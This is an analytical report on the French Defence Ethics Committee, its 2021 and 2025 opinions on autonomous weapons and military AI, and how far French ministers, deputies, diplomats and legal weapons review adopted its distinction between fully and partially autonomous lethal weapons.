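# The French Defence Ethics Committee's influence on the Ministry of Armed Forces' AI policy

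## What is the Defence Ethics Committee, and what did it recommend in 2021?

The Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) is an advisory body of 18 people at the French Ministry of Armed Forces. The armed forces minister names its members, who advise on ethical questions raised by new military technology and changes in the military profession. Florence Parly, minister from 2017 to 2022, launched the committee on 10 January 2020. By the end of 2025 it had delivered seven reports, known as opinions (avis). Two deal directly with artificial intelligence. The April 2021 opinion covers autonomy in lethal weapons, and the January 2025 opinion covers the armed forces' use of AI.

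The committee's advice is not binding, and its effect is hard to establish. The ministry does not make public much of its weapons law and procurement practice. It also had a policy on autonomous weapons before the committee first met, so agreement between that policy and the committee's advice is, by itself, weak evidence of influence.

### Why Parly created the committee

Parly announced the committee in a speech about AI at the Saclay research campus outside Paris on 5 April 2019. In *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, Parly (2019) called AI indispensable to the armed forces' operational superiority and promised 100 million euros a year for it from 2019 to 2025. She described the weapons that critics call killer robots as systems able to act without any human supervision, alter the framework of their mission and give themselves new missions. She said that no such weapon existed in any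 theatre of operations, but that the debate was legitimate and that France had opened it at the United Nations in 2013.

Parly said that France refuses to entrust a life-or-death decision to a machine that acts fully autonomously and escapes all human control, a position she attributed to the president. She added that France would not deploy such systems: "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day", in the committee's later English translation. Military AI would follow three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command. Parly also said that she had decided to strengthen legal weapons review, which checks whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and that the ministry's procurement directorate, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), was already writing a guide to the controlled development of AI systems.

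The committee cannot take credit for the renunciation, the three principles or the decision to strengthen legal review, because all of these were already policy or work in progress nine months before its launch.

Parly said she was creating the committee to ensure every day that these principles held over time, and to inform the ministry's ethical thinking as new uses of AI appeared. National standing was also a motive, since France would be the first major military power with a permanent body of this kind. The government repeated the point about a permanent body within days, when it answered a question in the National Assembly from the deputy Loïc Kervran (2019).

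At the launch, Parly (2020, *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*) gave the members two subjects. One was the "augmented soldier", whose physical or mental capacities technology has raised. The other was the ethical rules for autonomous weapons, on which she wanted first views by the summer of 2020. She restated the renunciation, so the minister had already answered the main question about these weapons before the members began work. She also said that the debate would help the ministry respond thoughtfully to "attacks" on military AI, by which she seems to have meant political criticism, and that these were already real at European and international level. The committee was therefore to help make the case for French military AI as well as examine it.

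### Members and powers

Parly signed the founding order, the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019), on 17 July 2019. Under the order, the committee contributes to thinking on defence questions and makes any ethical proposals or recommendations it finds useful. It may not deal with questions directly tied to the conduct of operations, or with pending litigation. The order does not provide for the daily watch over principles that Parly had spoken of at Saclay, and the committee has no power to inspect programmes or audit decisions.

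Four people may refer a question to the committee: the minister, the chief of defence staff, the head of the DGA and the ministry's secretary general for administration. The chair may also decide that the committee will take up a question on its own initiative, without the minister's permission. Meetings are closed, and opinions go to the minister, who decides whether to publish them. No article requires the minister to follow an opinion, reply to it or give reasons for ignoring it.

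Under the order, the chair may not be in active service at the ministry, and the vice-chair is either a serving inspector general of the armed forces or a general who has left active service. Of the other sixteen members, the chief of defence staff proposes four, the head of the DGA two and the secretary general two. The minister chooses the other eight, six for their professional, scientific or academic competence and two without that requirement. Terms last three years and can be renewed once.

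The committee mixes insiders and outsiders. The membership list in the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) includes Rear-Admiral Laurent Hermann, air force colonel Bruno Paupy, military legal adviser Aurélie Lecam, two DGA staff (procurement engineer Michel Gostiaux and Cathy Thilly-Soussan, an adviser on finance, law and ethics) and Guillaume Schlumberger, who then ran the ministry's directorate for defence strategy. The list also includes a neurologist, a historian, a geopolitics specialist, the head of the Crédit Mutuel bank and Catherine Tessier, a researcher at the state aerospace laboratory ONERA. Eleven of the 18 were still members in 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du Comité d'éthique de la défense*, including both DGA members and Colonel Paupy, who by then commanded the national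 air operations centre.

Such a membership brings knowledge that an outside panel would lack, and the order allows members to see classified information. But this membership also makes the committee's influence harder to trace. If the same phrase appears in an opinion and in a later DGA document, the DGA may have borrowed it from the committee, or a DGA member may have brought it to the committee.

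Bernard Pêcheur, a retired section president of the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), had chaired the committee for almost six years when he appeared before the National Assembly's defence commission on 17 December 2025. According to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025), he told deputies that Parly had created the committee to spell out the ethical challenges of new kinds of conflict and new technology, propose options to the authorities and inform citizens, not to punish faults or cover blind spots in the ethical and legal supervision of the forces. Its ultimate aim was to help the armed forces keep their operational superiority while preserving their values. He said that all seven of its opinions were public and that the next would deal with high-intensity warfare. Later in the hearing he described the committee's remit as exclusively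 the use of arms, which is narrower than the one in the founding order and hard to reconcile with an earlier opinion on ethics in military training.

Most of the questions that followed concerned sexual violence in the armed forces, because Pêcheur also chairs the body that monitors the ministry's plan against it. Only one deputy, José Gonzalez of the Rassemblement National, asked about AI. He asked whether a soldier is still responsible for a decision when there is no time to question an AI system's output, and whether the committee had identified "cognitive red lines" past which a human no longer controls the decision. Pêcheur did not name a cognitive threshold, but he cited the main recommendations of the January 2025 opinion, including adapted legal review, sovereign data, and training to prevent overconfidence and to prepare for work without AI support. He said human responsibility remained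 central, though it could not always take the form of a "red button", given the pace of operations.

He also did not tell the deputies what the ministry had done with the ethics committee's advice, and nobody asked. He could report that the ministry had carried out 45 of the 52 measures in its plan against sexual violence by April 2025, but he gave no such count for the ethics committee's opinions. The plan rests on a ministerial instruction and has a steering committee.

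### The 2021 opinion: two kinds of weapon

The opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons is dated 29 April 2021 and contains six principles and 25 guidelines. The committee first considered the word "autonomous", which its members thought misleading for machines because such machines run on software whose rules humans write. They therefore adopted the robotics definition of an autonomous machine as one that can compute and carry out non-trivial actions in a changing environment without help from another agent, within specifications set by people. Using this definition, they distinguished two kinds of lethal weapon.

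A fully autonomous weapon (SALA in French, LAWS in the official English text) is programmed so that it can change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. It can also compute decisions and act on them without human commanders assessing the situation.

With a partially autonomous weapon (SALIA, or PALWS in English), commanders assess the situation and then, on their own responsibility, assign the weapon to compute and carry out tasks in critical functions, such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. These tasks are subject to conditions and to limits of space and time. The weapon must have technical safeguards or built-in features that prevent failures and misuse, and stop commanders from giving up their two essential duties of assessing the situation and reporting.

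Commanders may assign engagement to a partially autonomous system, so a human need not approve each shot. In discussing the risks of this category, the committee cited the American Phalanx gun, which defends a warship by detecting, classifying and engaging incoming threats without human intervention once a crew has switched it on. Simpler devices fall below both categories. A naval mine that reacts to a passing ship is considered automated rather than autonomous, and the opinion does not cover remotely piloted drones.

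The committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon is close to the position France defended in Geneva in August 2019, which covered systems able to define or alter their mission without human validation and to use lethal force without human oversight. The ministry's joint doctrine centre also already had a category of "semi-autonomous" systems, which carry out their tasks alone but cannot alter their programming without human intervention. The committee added a category built around lethal weapons and the duties of command, and attached conditions to it.

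The committee's definition is narrower than the one two deputies, Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, had proposed in a parliamentary report of July 2020. Theirs covered weapons that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment, which could include many of the weapons that the committee would permit. The class that the committee would forbid consists of machines that France believed did not yet exist, and some experts whom the committee mentioned thought the idea of a machine that modifies its own programming was close to a contradiction in terms.

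The border between the two classes is also less firm than the definitions suggest. The committee accepted that, in exceptional cases, departing from the specifications might bring an operational advantage that commanders would find acceptable. It concluded that maintaining the distinction required technical and organisational safeguards as well as proper human use. It preferred that systems learn offline rather than during a mission, but the corresponding guideline only calls for clear conditions on learning during missions.

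### Why refuse one and permit the other

The committee called the government's renunciation of fully autonomous weapons "unquestionably sound" and gave four reasons.

The first is the chain of command. A weapon that rewrites its own rules follows rules that no commander set, which breaks the line of authority and responsibility from political leaders to soldiers.

The committee also drew on the free disposal of the armed forces (*libre disposition de la force armée*), a principle of French constitutional law that the Constitutional Council recognised in 2014 and 2015. It derives from the constitutional articles that give the president and the government authority over national defence. As Pêcheur explained to deputies in 2025, the Council had used it to set limits on soldiers' elected mandates and on some of their rights. The committee reasoned that if a weapon can redefine its mission, the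 state no longer freely disposes of its own force.

The third reason, which the committee stated more cautiously, is that fully autonomous weapons would give no assurance of complying with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The committee gave the example of an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Even a trained soldier does not always judge such a case the same way, because the answer depends on context and on weak signals from the surroundings.

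Finally, such weapons would contradict military ethics, which commit French soldiers to honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity. The committee feared that letting a machine decide whether to fire could cause an identity crisis in the forces.

The arguments from command and from the constitution are the strongest, largely because the weapons are defined as acting without any assessment by commanders, which obviously puts them outside command. The other two arguments also apply to partially autonomous weapons, which the committee did not want to rule out. A partially autonomous weapon that classifies people would also have to classify the armed adolescent, and a soldier might feel the same unease at letting it fire. The committee answered that assigning functions to such weapons is not in itself contrary to honour or dignity, provided that commanders keep control and the right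 guarantees are in place.

Parly had said in her Saclay speech that France would not deploy fully autonomous weapons. The committee went further and said France should also refuse to manufacture or export them. It recommended continuing research on them, partly so that France could defend itself against enemies that use such weapons.

### The "5 Cs" and the guidelines

The committee saw real military advantages in partially autonomous weapons, including faster reactions, better precision and less danger to soldiers. It set against them the risks of blind trust in the machine, blurred responsibility after an accident, cyber attack, and leaders who might resort to force too readily because no French lives were at stake. France should consider designing and using these weapons only if it can meet five sets of guarantees, the "5 Cs":

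- Command: a chain of responsibility and control that stays intact from design to use.
- Risk control: risk analysis, technical and operational validation, and systematic feedback from use.
- Compliance: legal checks at the right stages throughout the weapon's life.
- Competence: training for soldiers, and awareness of the issues among the authorities above them.
- Confidence: qualification of critical automated functions (the formal technical finding that they meet their requirements), and control over the weapon's hardware and software.

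The committee developed these headings into 25 guidelines. Eight concern use, nine design and five training, while the remaining three cover research and updating the opinion. For instance, the committee recommended that commanders define an employment framework for every mission of a partially autonomous weapon, specifying its target, limits of space and time, constraints and rules of engagement. The weapon should never operate without that framework, or be able to go outside it unless the chain of command intervenes.

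The committee recommended that designers build in mechanisms that keep the weapon under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary". It chose the words "if necessary" because it regarded an off switch as one safeguard among several, alongside constant communication with command, tracking of the machine's position, and self-destruction if the link fails. Pêcheur's 2025 remark about the red button is consistent with this view.

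The committee recommended teaching the use of these technologies at every level of command and operation, starting with initial military training. It wanted soldiers to understand how blind trust in an automated system can grow, and to be able to judge its suggestions instead of just accepting them.

None of the guidelines has a deadline, and few identify the office that should act. Several recommend continuing existing work, such as training or research on autonomy, so if the ministry did continue it, that would not be evidence that the committee had persuaded it.

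### Why the committee left out decision support

The opinion does not cover software that helps a human to decide, such as a system that identifies and classifies possible targets and passes the result to an officer. The committee calls these *systèmes non létaux d'aide à la décision* (non-lethal decision support systems) and excludes them by definition, even when they contribute to combat. It reasoned that such a system is not lethal in itself, because a human takes the critical decision that follows. These systems do raise ethical problems, but the committee thought these could be separated from the problems of autonomous weapons and saw no benefit in treating the two together.

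There was probably also a practical reason. On 18 January 2021, three months before the committee finished this opinion, Parly had asked it for another on the digital environment of combatants. In that opinion, from April 2022, the committee described the request as an extension of its work on autonomous weapons.

The exclusion is awkward in practice because identification and classification count as critical functions when a weapon performs them, but fall outside the opinion when a separate program performs them and a person then pulls the trigger. An officer who receives targets faster than anyone can check them faces the same risk of blind trust that the committee described for weapons. The exclusion also covered an area where the ministry was about to spend money. At Saclay, Parly had listed decision and planning support first among six priority areas for AI equipment. The committee did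 not return to the subject until its January 2025 opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*.

### Three grades of influence

Much of the opinion overlaps with what the ministry already thought or did, so it helps to distinguish between degrees of influence the committee might have had.

The weakest grade of influence is endorsement, in which the committee approves a policy that a minister has already chosen and perhaps supplies better reasons for it. The committee's support for renouncing fully autonomous weapons is an example. Endorsement can still make a policy harder to abandon.

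The committee has a stronger form of influence when the ministry adopts its language. A term, definition or distinction that appears in ministerial speeches, doctrine or diplomatic texts only after the committee's opinion would show this. The obvious candidate is the category of partially autonomous weapons. Because ministry staff sit on the committee, an explicit reference to the opinion is much better evidence than similar wording.

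The strongest grade of influence is a change in procedure, such as a new step in legal weapons review, a new requirement in a procurement programme, or a new duty for a commander. Establishing it requires the rule before the committee's opinion, the rule afterwards, and some evidence that the committee's advice led to the change.

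## Did ministers adopt its line between banned and permitted autonomous weapons?

Ministers quickly adopted the committee's opposition to fully autonomous weapons, but it is unclear when they accepted partially autonomous ones. When the armed forces ministry published the committee's opinion in April 2021, it condemned fully autonomous weapons in similar terms. It took no position on partially autonomous weapons, which the committee would allow under conditions. By March 2026, the ministry had told the National Assembly that France wanted to regulate these weapons rather than ban them, and it called them SALIA, the committee's term. The ministry did not accept the committee's conditions in either statement.

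### Parly's response

The ministry said in its April 2021 statement, which the technology news site ActuIA reported, that it "condemns any desire to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapon systems". It described these as systems able to change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework initially set for them.

The ministry probably took both the description and the word "export" from the committee's opinion, since France's 2019 definition at the UN did not mention rules for using force and Parly's Saclay promise did not cover exports. The promise not to export was a small concession, however, because the weapon does not exist.

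The ministry said only that Parly would comment on partially autonomous weapons once her departments had carefully studied the opinion.

Parly spoke about the opinion eleven days after its publication, at the Creil air base north of Paris, with Pêcheur in the audience. In that speech, *Discours de Florence Parly, ministre des Armées, sur l'intelligence artificielle de défense* (Parly, 2021), she repeated her Saclay refusal almost word for word, along with the three principles for military AI. She said the committee's conclusions reinforced positions France had held for several years. She also called the committee a compass, and said that having an independent body study these questions let the ministry free up research without crossing "the red lines that we have drawn".

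In her Creil speech, Parly cited the committee in support of a policy she already had, so this was not a case of the committee influencing her. She did not mention partially autonomous weapons or any of the 25 guidelines. If the speech was the promised response, it left out the part of the opinion on which the ministry had reserved its view. The speech does not show that she adopted the committee's category, and it is unclear whether she gave a fuller answer before she left office in 2022.

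The ministry may also have had the opinion months before it was published. In its 2025 opinion, the Comité d'éthique de la défense dated the earlier text 29 April 2021 in the preamble but 6 January 2021 in two footnotes, without explaining the difference. Most likely, the committee delivered the text in January and the ministry published it in April.

Two other dates fit this explanation. Parly's next request to the Comité d'éthique de la défense, for an opinion on combatants' digital environment, is dated 18 January 2021, twelve days after the earlier date. The committee's first opinion, on the augmented soldier, was also published after a delay. *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré*, a critical article in *Le Monde* (Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos, 2021), reports that Parly received it on 18 September 2020 and that it became public in early December. The footnotes may still contain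 a mistake. But if the 6 January date is right, the ministry had almost four months to form a view on partially autonomous weapons and still did not have one to announce.

### The augmented soldier: a clearer case of adoption

Parly had responded quite differently to the augmented soldier opinion. In a December 2020 speech, which the Ministère des Armées published, she listed recommendations that "will guide our action" and summed them up as yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's genetic mutation. The forces would always look for alternatives to invasive changes, meaning those that cross the barrier of the body, so they would try to put a chip in a uniform before putting one under the skin. Informed consent would be the norm, and any exception would need justification. Augmentations would have to be reversible, because soldiers return to civilian life, and must not endanger health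 or safety.

Parly added that the opinion was not final and that the ministry would reconsider it regularly as the technology developed. She also said that, caffeine and vaccination aside, invasive augmentation did not exist in the French forces and was not on their agenda. The commitments therefore required the forces to give up little in the short run, as did the refusal of fully autonomous weapons. But they were specific, and Parly presented them as the committee's recommendations.

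The committee went further in its 2025 opinion, writing that any use of AI to augment soldiers should follow "the ministry's doctrine on the matter" and citing only its own 2020 opinion. Parly's speech makes it plausible that the 2020 opinion had become doctrine, but this is the committee's description of its own success. A ministerial instruction adopting the recommendations would be much better evidence.

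The two responses probably differ because of timing. When the minister asked for advice on augmentation, she had no public position as settled as hers on autonomous weapons, so the committee could supply one. She had announced the main decision on autonomous weapons before the committee existed, and the committee's main contribution was a category of weapon she had not asked it to approve.

### Which words were new

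The United States had separated autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in 2012, so the committee did not originate the idea of a category below full autonomy. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then a member of the committee and director of the ministry's strategic research institute, acknowledged the American precedent in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021). He thought the category was new terminology in French, especially in a ministerial document. If he is right, the ministry's later use of the word SALIA is better evidence of the committee's influence than its use of the distinction.

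Sébastien Lecornu, who became armed forces minister in 2022, asked the committee for its opinion on military AI. He evidently had some use for its advice, but we can't tell from the request what he thought of the 2021 line. In December 2024, during his tenure, the foreign ministry gave a detailed statement of French policy in reply to the deputy Arnaud Le Gall, who had asked what France was doing to obtain a treaty (Le Gall, *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes*, 2024).

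The foreign ministry said France supported a legally binding protocol with a "dual approach". States would renounce weapons that operate outside any form of human control, which the ministry called fully autonomous. They would also take measures to ensure that weapons with autonomy in their critical functions, which it called partially autonomous, comply with international humanitarian law.

The first half of this formula is close to what France said in 2019, before the committee existed. The second half resembles the committee's category, and "partially autonomous" matches the opinion's official English text. But the foreign ministry did not cite the committee, and the phrase "critical functions" was already in the July 2020 parliamentary report by Gouttefarde and de Ganay, which the Socialist deputy Pierre Pribetich quoted in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des affaires européennes*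 (2026). The answer is consistent with the committee's influence but does not establish it.

The armed forces ministry's answer to a deputy's question, given on 3 March 2026 when Catherine Vautrin was minister, is better evidence. In September 2025, the deputy Michèle Tabarot had asked the minister for AI what France would do to promote international rules on military AI (*Risques liés à l'usage de l'IA dans les systèmes militaires*). The government passed the question to the armed forces ministry, which replied that France wants to prohibit fully autonomous systems and regulate the development and use of "systems integrating autonomy (SALIA)". The ministry mentioned both the 2021 and 2025 opinions.

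| Text | Weapons to refuse | Weapons to permit |
|---|---|---|
| France at the UN, August 2019 | Able to define or alter their mission framework without human validation, and to use lethal force without human control or supervision | No separate autonomous category; France wanted to avoid confusion with existing remote-controlled, automated and AI-assisted systems |
| Committee, April 2021 | Able to change their own rules beyond a set framework and to act without an assessment by command | SALIA: command assigns critical tasks within limits, and safeguards prevent misuse |
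| Armed forces ministry, April 2021 | Able to change their rules for lethal force beyond the initial framework | No view yet |
| Foreign ministry, December 2024 | Operating outside any form of human control | "Partially autonomous", in conformity with humanitarian law |
| Armed forces ministry, March 2026 | Fully autonomous, where compatibility with international law "could not be guaranteed" | SALIA, under rules on development and use |

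The term SALIA survived, but the 2024 and 2026 answers omit the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon as a machine that rewrites its own rules, which the ministry had used in April 2021. The omission could matter in practice if a commander releases a weapon with fixed rules but sets no limits on where or for how long it may search for targets. Under the committee's definition, this weapon is not a SALA, because it cannot change its rules. It is not a SALIA, because it has no limits. The foreign ministry's formula, which depends only on whether the weapon is outside human control, could cover it.

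The 2026 answer is also ambiguous. Its clause about compatibility with international law could describe all fully autonomous weapons or limit the ban to those that fail a legal test. The second reading would make the ban narrower than the committee's refusal, which does not depend only on how well a machine might one day comply with the law.

It is also unclear how much credit the ministry was giving the committee. It said that France had set up the committee to identify the issues the technology raises, but not that the committee's advice had shaped the policy. Pribetich went further in July 2026, telling fellow deputies that the 2021 opinion was the basis for the government's doctrine on killer robots, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026). But he is not a member of the government, and because the refusal predates the opinion, his claim is plausible only for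 the distinction between the two classes.

### France's position as the UN mandate ended

France has pursued this policy mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with at least 126 parties that restricts particular types of weapon. A group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons had until 2026 to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument. According to the Assemblée nationale minutes, Vincent Ledoux, a deputy from the presidential party, placed France in a middle camp with Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan. About twenty states, including Austria and Mexico, wanted an immediate ban, while the United States considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

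The sixth principle in the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) held that any future prohibition in French or international law should not extend to partially autonomous weapons, provided that human command keeps its role. The committee also recommended explaining the French position abroad, but it had not asked for a treaty. The treaty France says it wants fits this important principle well, but French diplomats had their own reasons to seek a treaty that military powers might sign.

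Those reasons also explain why France prefers this forum, even though any party can block a decision. In its 2024 answer to Le Gall, the foreign ministry said that only the convention could produce measures that the states able to build such weapons would accept and carry out. France voted for a 2024 General Assembly resolution proposed by Austria and others, but did not want the resulting consultations to compete with the expert group. It also feared that Russia would use them as a pretext to paralyse the group further. Aurélien Saintoul, a deputy from La France insoumise, called this hypocrisy and, in the June 2026 debate reproduced in Pribetich's report, accused France of using other states' refusal as an excuse not to move.

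In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations (2026) transcript of a preparatory meeting. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that 128 states had joined the consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which also reported campaigners' complaints that leading countries were stalling.

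France did not block the consensus report, but it did not necessarily obtain the two-part protocol it had proposed. Agreeing on elements is also a step short of negotiating a treaty. The next decision was up to the convention's review conference, which Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* listed for 16–20 November 2026.

### Could a state get around the line?

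In his June 2026 report, Pribetich described the distinction between SALA and SALIA as the French approach, but called its criterion excessively formal and open to circumvention. If the law fixes a threshold, he argued, states have a reason to build weapons that fall just below it and can quickly move above it. Such a weapon would count as controlled in peacetime, but in war its owner would be tempted to switch it to a higher level of autonomy. He compared this, with reservations, to thresholds in nuclear arms control. He preferred to test whether human control is real, which depends on what operators know, how much time they have, whether they can interrupt the system and how predictably it behaves.

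The committee had anticipated part of this objection by demanding technical or organisational safeguards, such as built-in devices or technical certification, in addition to proper use. Its guidelines tie a partially autonomous weapon to its employment framework and bar it from giving another such weapon a mission beyond the original framework without command's approval. Command must explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation. A weapon with a hidden mode that let it set its own limits would violate these requirements.

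The answer protects well against a malfunctioning machine or a careless operator, but much less well against the case that worried Pribetich, in which the state itself loosens the limits. The committee entrusts changes to the chain of command, which would make any wartime decision to allow more autonomy. It also accepts organisational safeguards as an alternative to technical ones, and an organisation can withdraw its own rules. The guidelines do not provide for checks by anyone outside the ministry.

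In June 2021, Jeangène Vilmer had responded in the American defence publication *War on the Rocks* to a related objection, that France might be legitimising the weapons armies will buy by rejecting only those that nobody wants. He called the concern legitimate but said that the committee had not meant to approve any category. He argued that armies will introduce autonomy gradually, although debate had treated it as something a weapon either has or lacks. He therefore considered partially autonomous weapons the class worth discussing, and said that whether they are legitimate depends on the conditions. His examples included existing weapons such as the Israeli Harop and Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions, which wait over an area before attacking.

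This is a fair defence of the category, but it depends almost entirely on the conditions, which are not binding. It is also in tension with the opinion, which says the two classes differ in nature, not degree. The two can be reconciled if autonomy increases gradually up to the point where a machine can rewrite its own rules. But that puts the line very high on the scale and permits most of the weapons that trouble critics.

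The Comité d'éthique de la défense made the problem more acute in its 2025 opinion, which recommended that AI technologies allow commanders and their delegates to vary how far certain functions are automated. It had in mind situations such as saturation attacks, when people cannot react fast enough. Saintoul objected in July 2026 that this opened the way to "autonomy contracts", which he thought raise problems very close to those of fully autonomous weapons. He was wrong to say that the 2021 opinion had ruled out autonomy, since it expressly allowed SALIA. Pribetich replied that the 2025 opinion was not specifically about autonomous weapons and continued the earlier one. Still, a weapon whose automation a delegate can increase under pressure is close to the kind Pribetich had warned about a month earlier.

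### The vote of July 2026

On 15 July 2026, the National Assembly's foreign affairs commission adopted an amended version of a resolution that Pribetich and other Socialist deputies had proposed. The resolution calls for a binding treaty and a common European position, with a ban on weapons that by their nature cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulation of other weapons with autonomous functions. All votes cast were in favour, though the minutes list only twelve members as present.

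The committee's distinction helped produce this agreement. At the European affairs stage in June, Constance Le Grip of the presidential party proposed amendments to reaffirm the difference between SALA and SALIA. In July, Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq of the centre-right Horizons group said she would support the resolution only if it did not ban partial autonomy under human control. The commission also accepted Saintoul's amendment adding a reference to the 2025 opinion. He thought the resolution should address the opinion's ambiguity.

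But not all the deputies meant the same thing as the committee. Pribetich wrote in his report that with a SALIA the final decision to engage remains human, and he told the commission that control is effective only if a person can stop the system before any use of lethal force. The committee had required neither a human decision on each shot nor an off switch in every weapon, so some of the weapons it would permit might not meet Pribetich's requirements.

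The resolution would become final unless someone obtained a debate in the full Assembly, which had to be requested within fifteen clear days of the text's publication. It does not bind the government. Pribetich told the commission that the resolution would indicate the Assembly's wishes to the executive and leave the negotiating to diplomats.

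## Did its advice change legal weapons review and procurement?

The evidence does not establish that the committee's advice changed legal weapons review or procurement. When the committee wrote its 2021 opinion, France already reviewed the legality of weapons at each stage of procurement, and repeated the review when an upgrade changed a weapon's functions. The committee asked for further measures, above all a full review whenever a lethal weapon gained decision-making autonomy. In 2025 it repeated much of that request without reporting that the ministry had met it. The DGA's 2024 safety rules do not treat AI as a separate case.

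### How France reviews a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that is lawful on the open sea may be unlawful in a crowded strait, so reviewers have to know how the forces intend to use a weapon as well as what it is.

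Romane Malbec (2026), in *International humanitarian law challenged by the use of military AI*, identifies two rules about the weapon itself: it must not be inherently indiscriminate, that is, impossible to direct at a specific target, and it must not cause unnecessary suffering. Malbec cites the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who argue that autonomy alone breaks neither rule, as long as the system can receive reliable targeting information. If they are right, the main legal difficulties are how well an autonomous weapon works and where commanders use it.

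The Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Instruction N° 1618/ARM/CAB sur le déroulement des opérations d'armement* sets out when the review takes place in French procurement. Parly's office issued it on 15 February 2019, almost eleven months before the committee's launch. The instruction divides a weapons programme into preparation, production and use. The legality review (*examen de licéité*) takes place during preparation, when the military staffs and the DGA settle the weapon's functions, performance, timetable and cost. The review covers both the weapon and its rules of employment, and should normally come before the ministry approves the file that starts production.

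It is less clear who conducts the review. Programmes generally have a project team led jointly by a staff officer and a DGA official, but the passage on legality does not assign the review to them or to any other office. The committee did not name the reviewers either when it discussed legality in 2021 and 2025. This gap matters because a new review method would probably appear first in the reviewers' procedures.

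In paragraph 128 of its 2021 opinion, the Comité d'éthique de la défense acknowledged that France already applied the legal review at every stage of procurement, as required. For weapons in service, it quoted an existing rule, without naming its source, that calls for a new review when obsolescence or an innovation changes a weapon's functions in a way that could cast doubt on the earlier legal opinion. The 2019 instruction is consistent with this rule. When a new need or a technical advance adds functions to a weapon, the ministry can extend the preparation phase, open a new one or start a separate programme. A new preparation phase should lead to a new legality review.

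The committee therefore cannot take credit for review across the life cycle, or for the idea that an upgrade can reopen it.

### What the committee wanted to add

The existing rule depends on someone judging that a change could undermine the earlier legal opinion. The committee wanted a more definite trigger and called for a complete review whenever developers build decision-making autonomy into a lethal weapon, especially in identification, classification and opening fire. In guideline 15, it asked the ministry to define methods suited to such weapons but did not describe them. Appendix 5 comes closest, with a list of questions to ask while preparing a weapon with autonomous functions.

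Guideline 16 applies earlier, when the military first states its need. The 2019 instruction already required teams to analyse what a weapon must do and the value of different ways to do it, and to describe the main risks to schedule, technology, industry and international cooperation. The committee wanted a method that took account of the expected level of autonomy and set out the ethical risks of each function. The method would also cover off-the-shelf devices and software. The committee worried that soldiers might grow distant from the consequences of their actions, that human control might weaken, and that France might lose sovereign control of the weapon.

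Requiring an ethical analysis at the start was a clear addition, but it fits poorly with how the ministry buys software. The 2019 instruction encourages agile development, in which a system is delivered in short cycles, and allows for software that can't be fully specified at the outset. An early analysis may therefore describe a weapon quite different from the finished one. The committee partly addressed this by asking for the method to cover every later stage as well.

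The other two guidelines concern testing. The committee asked in guideline 13 for technical and operational validation of autonomous decision-making before a weapon enters service and throughout its life. It asked in guideline 18 for clearly defined qualification of critical functions, to allow control over the use of force and investigation after an incident. It also wanted a regulated process whenever the forces change a weapon's field of employment.

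The committee became concerned with investigation when it considered guns like the American Phalanx. If such a gun destroys a non-hostile aircraft, the fault might lie with the sailor who used it, the officer who chose to use it in that environment, or a designer who failed to document a known risk. The committee thought France's existing provisions for weapons accidents were robust, but it added a demand that qualification itself should make an inquiry possible.

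Part of guideline 18 probably endorsed an existing idea. The committee noted that the ministry had been studying the risks of AI since 2019, then described "one suggested approach", which weighs a function's possible impact against the amount of human supervision. Under this approach, functions with a large impact and little supervision need the most extensive qualification. The committee did not claim the idea as its own, and the idea may well have come from the ministry's studies.

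### An example: a ship's gun that learns to recognise targets

Suppose a French frigate has a close-in gun that fires on incoming objects when their speed and course match fixed rules. The navy then adds a classifier, a program trained on labelled radar and camera recordings to tell missiles and drones from aircraft, birds and boats. The barrel and ammunition stay the same, but a learned model now performs one of the critical functions.

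The first questions in Appendix 5 concern targeting: how the crew will designate targets, what criteria the system uses to recognise them, and whether it can estimate collateral damage. An engineer could write down the old gun's criteria, but for the new gun can give only a list of classes and the error rates from testing, which may not hold elsewhere. Jean-François Pelliard gives an example in *Ethique et systèmes d'armes autonomes*. A system trained to identify threats off Toulon, where hills surround the harbour and the traffic is naval ships and pleasure boats, will not suit Abu Dhabi, which has a desert coast and traditional Emirati vessels. Reviewers of the frigate's gun would therefore need to know where the recordings came from.

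The committee then asked whether the system should open fire without human intervention, and whether on enemies or only on enemy systems. A correct shot kills nobody if the classifier may select only missiles and uncrewed drones, but it can kill people if the classifier may also select small boats. The designers must also decide up to what point the ship's crew can cancel an engagement, and what the gun does when the classification is uncertain. That second decision is especially difficult when an object is probably a missile but might be a light aircraft, because holding fire endangers the ship. To answer the committee's question, the designers would have to choose a rule in advance, but the question does not specify which rule is acceptable.

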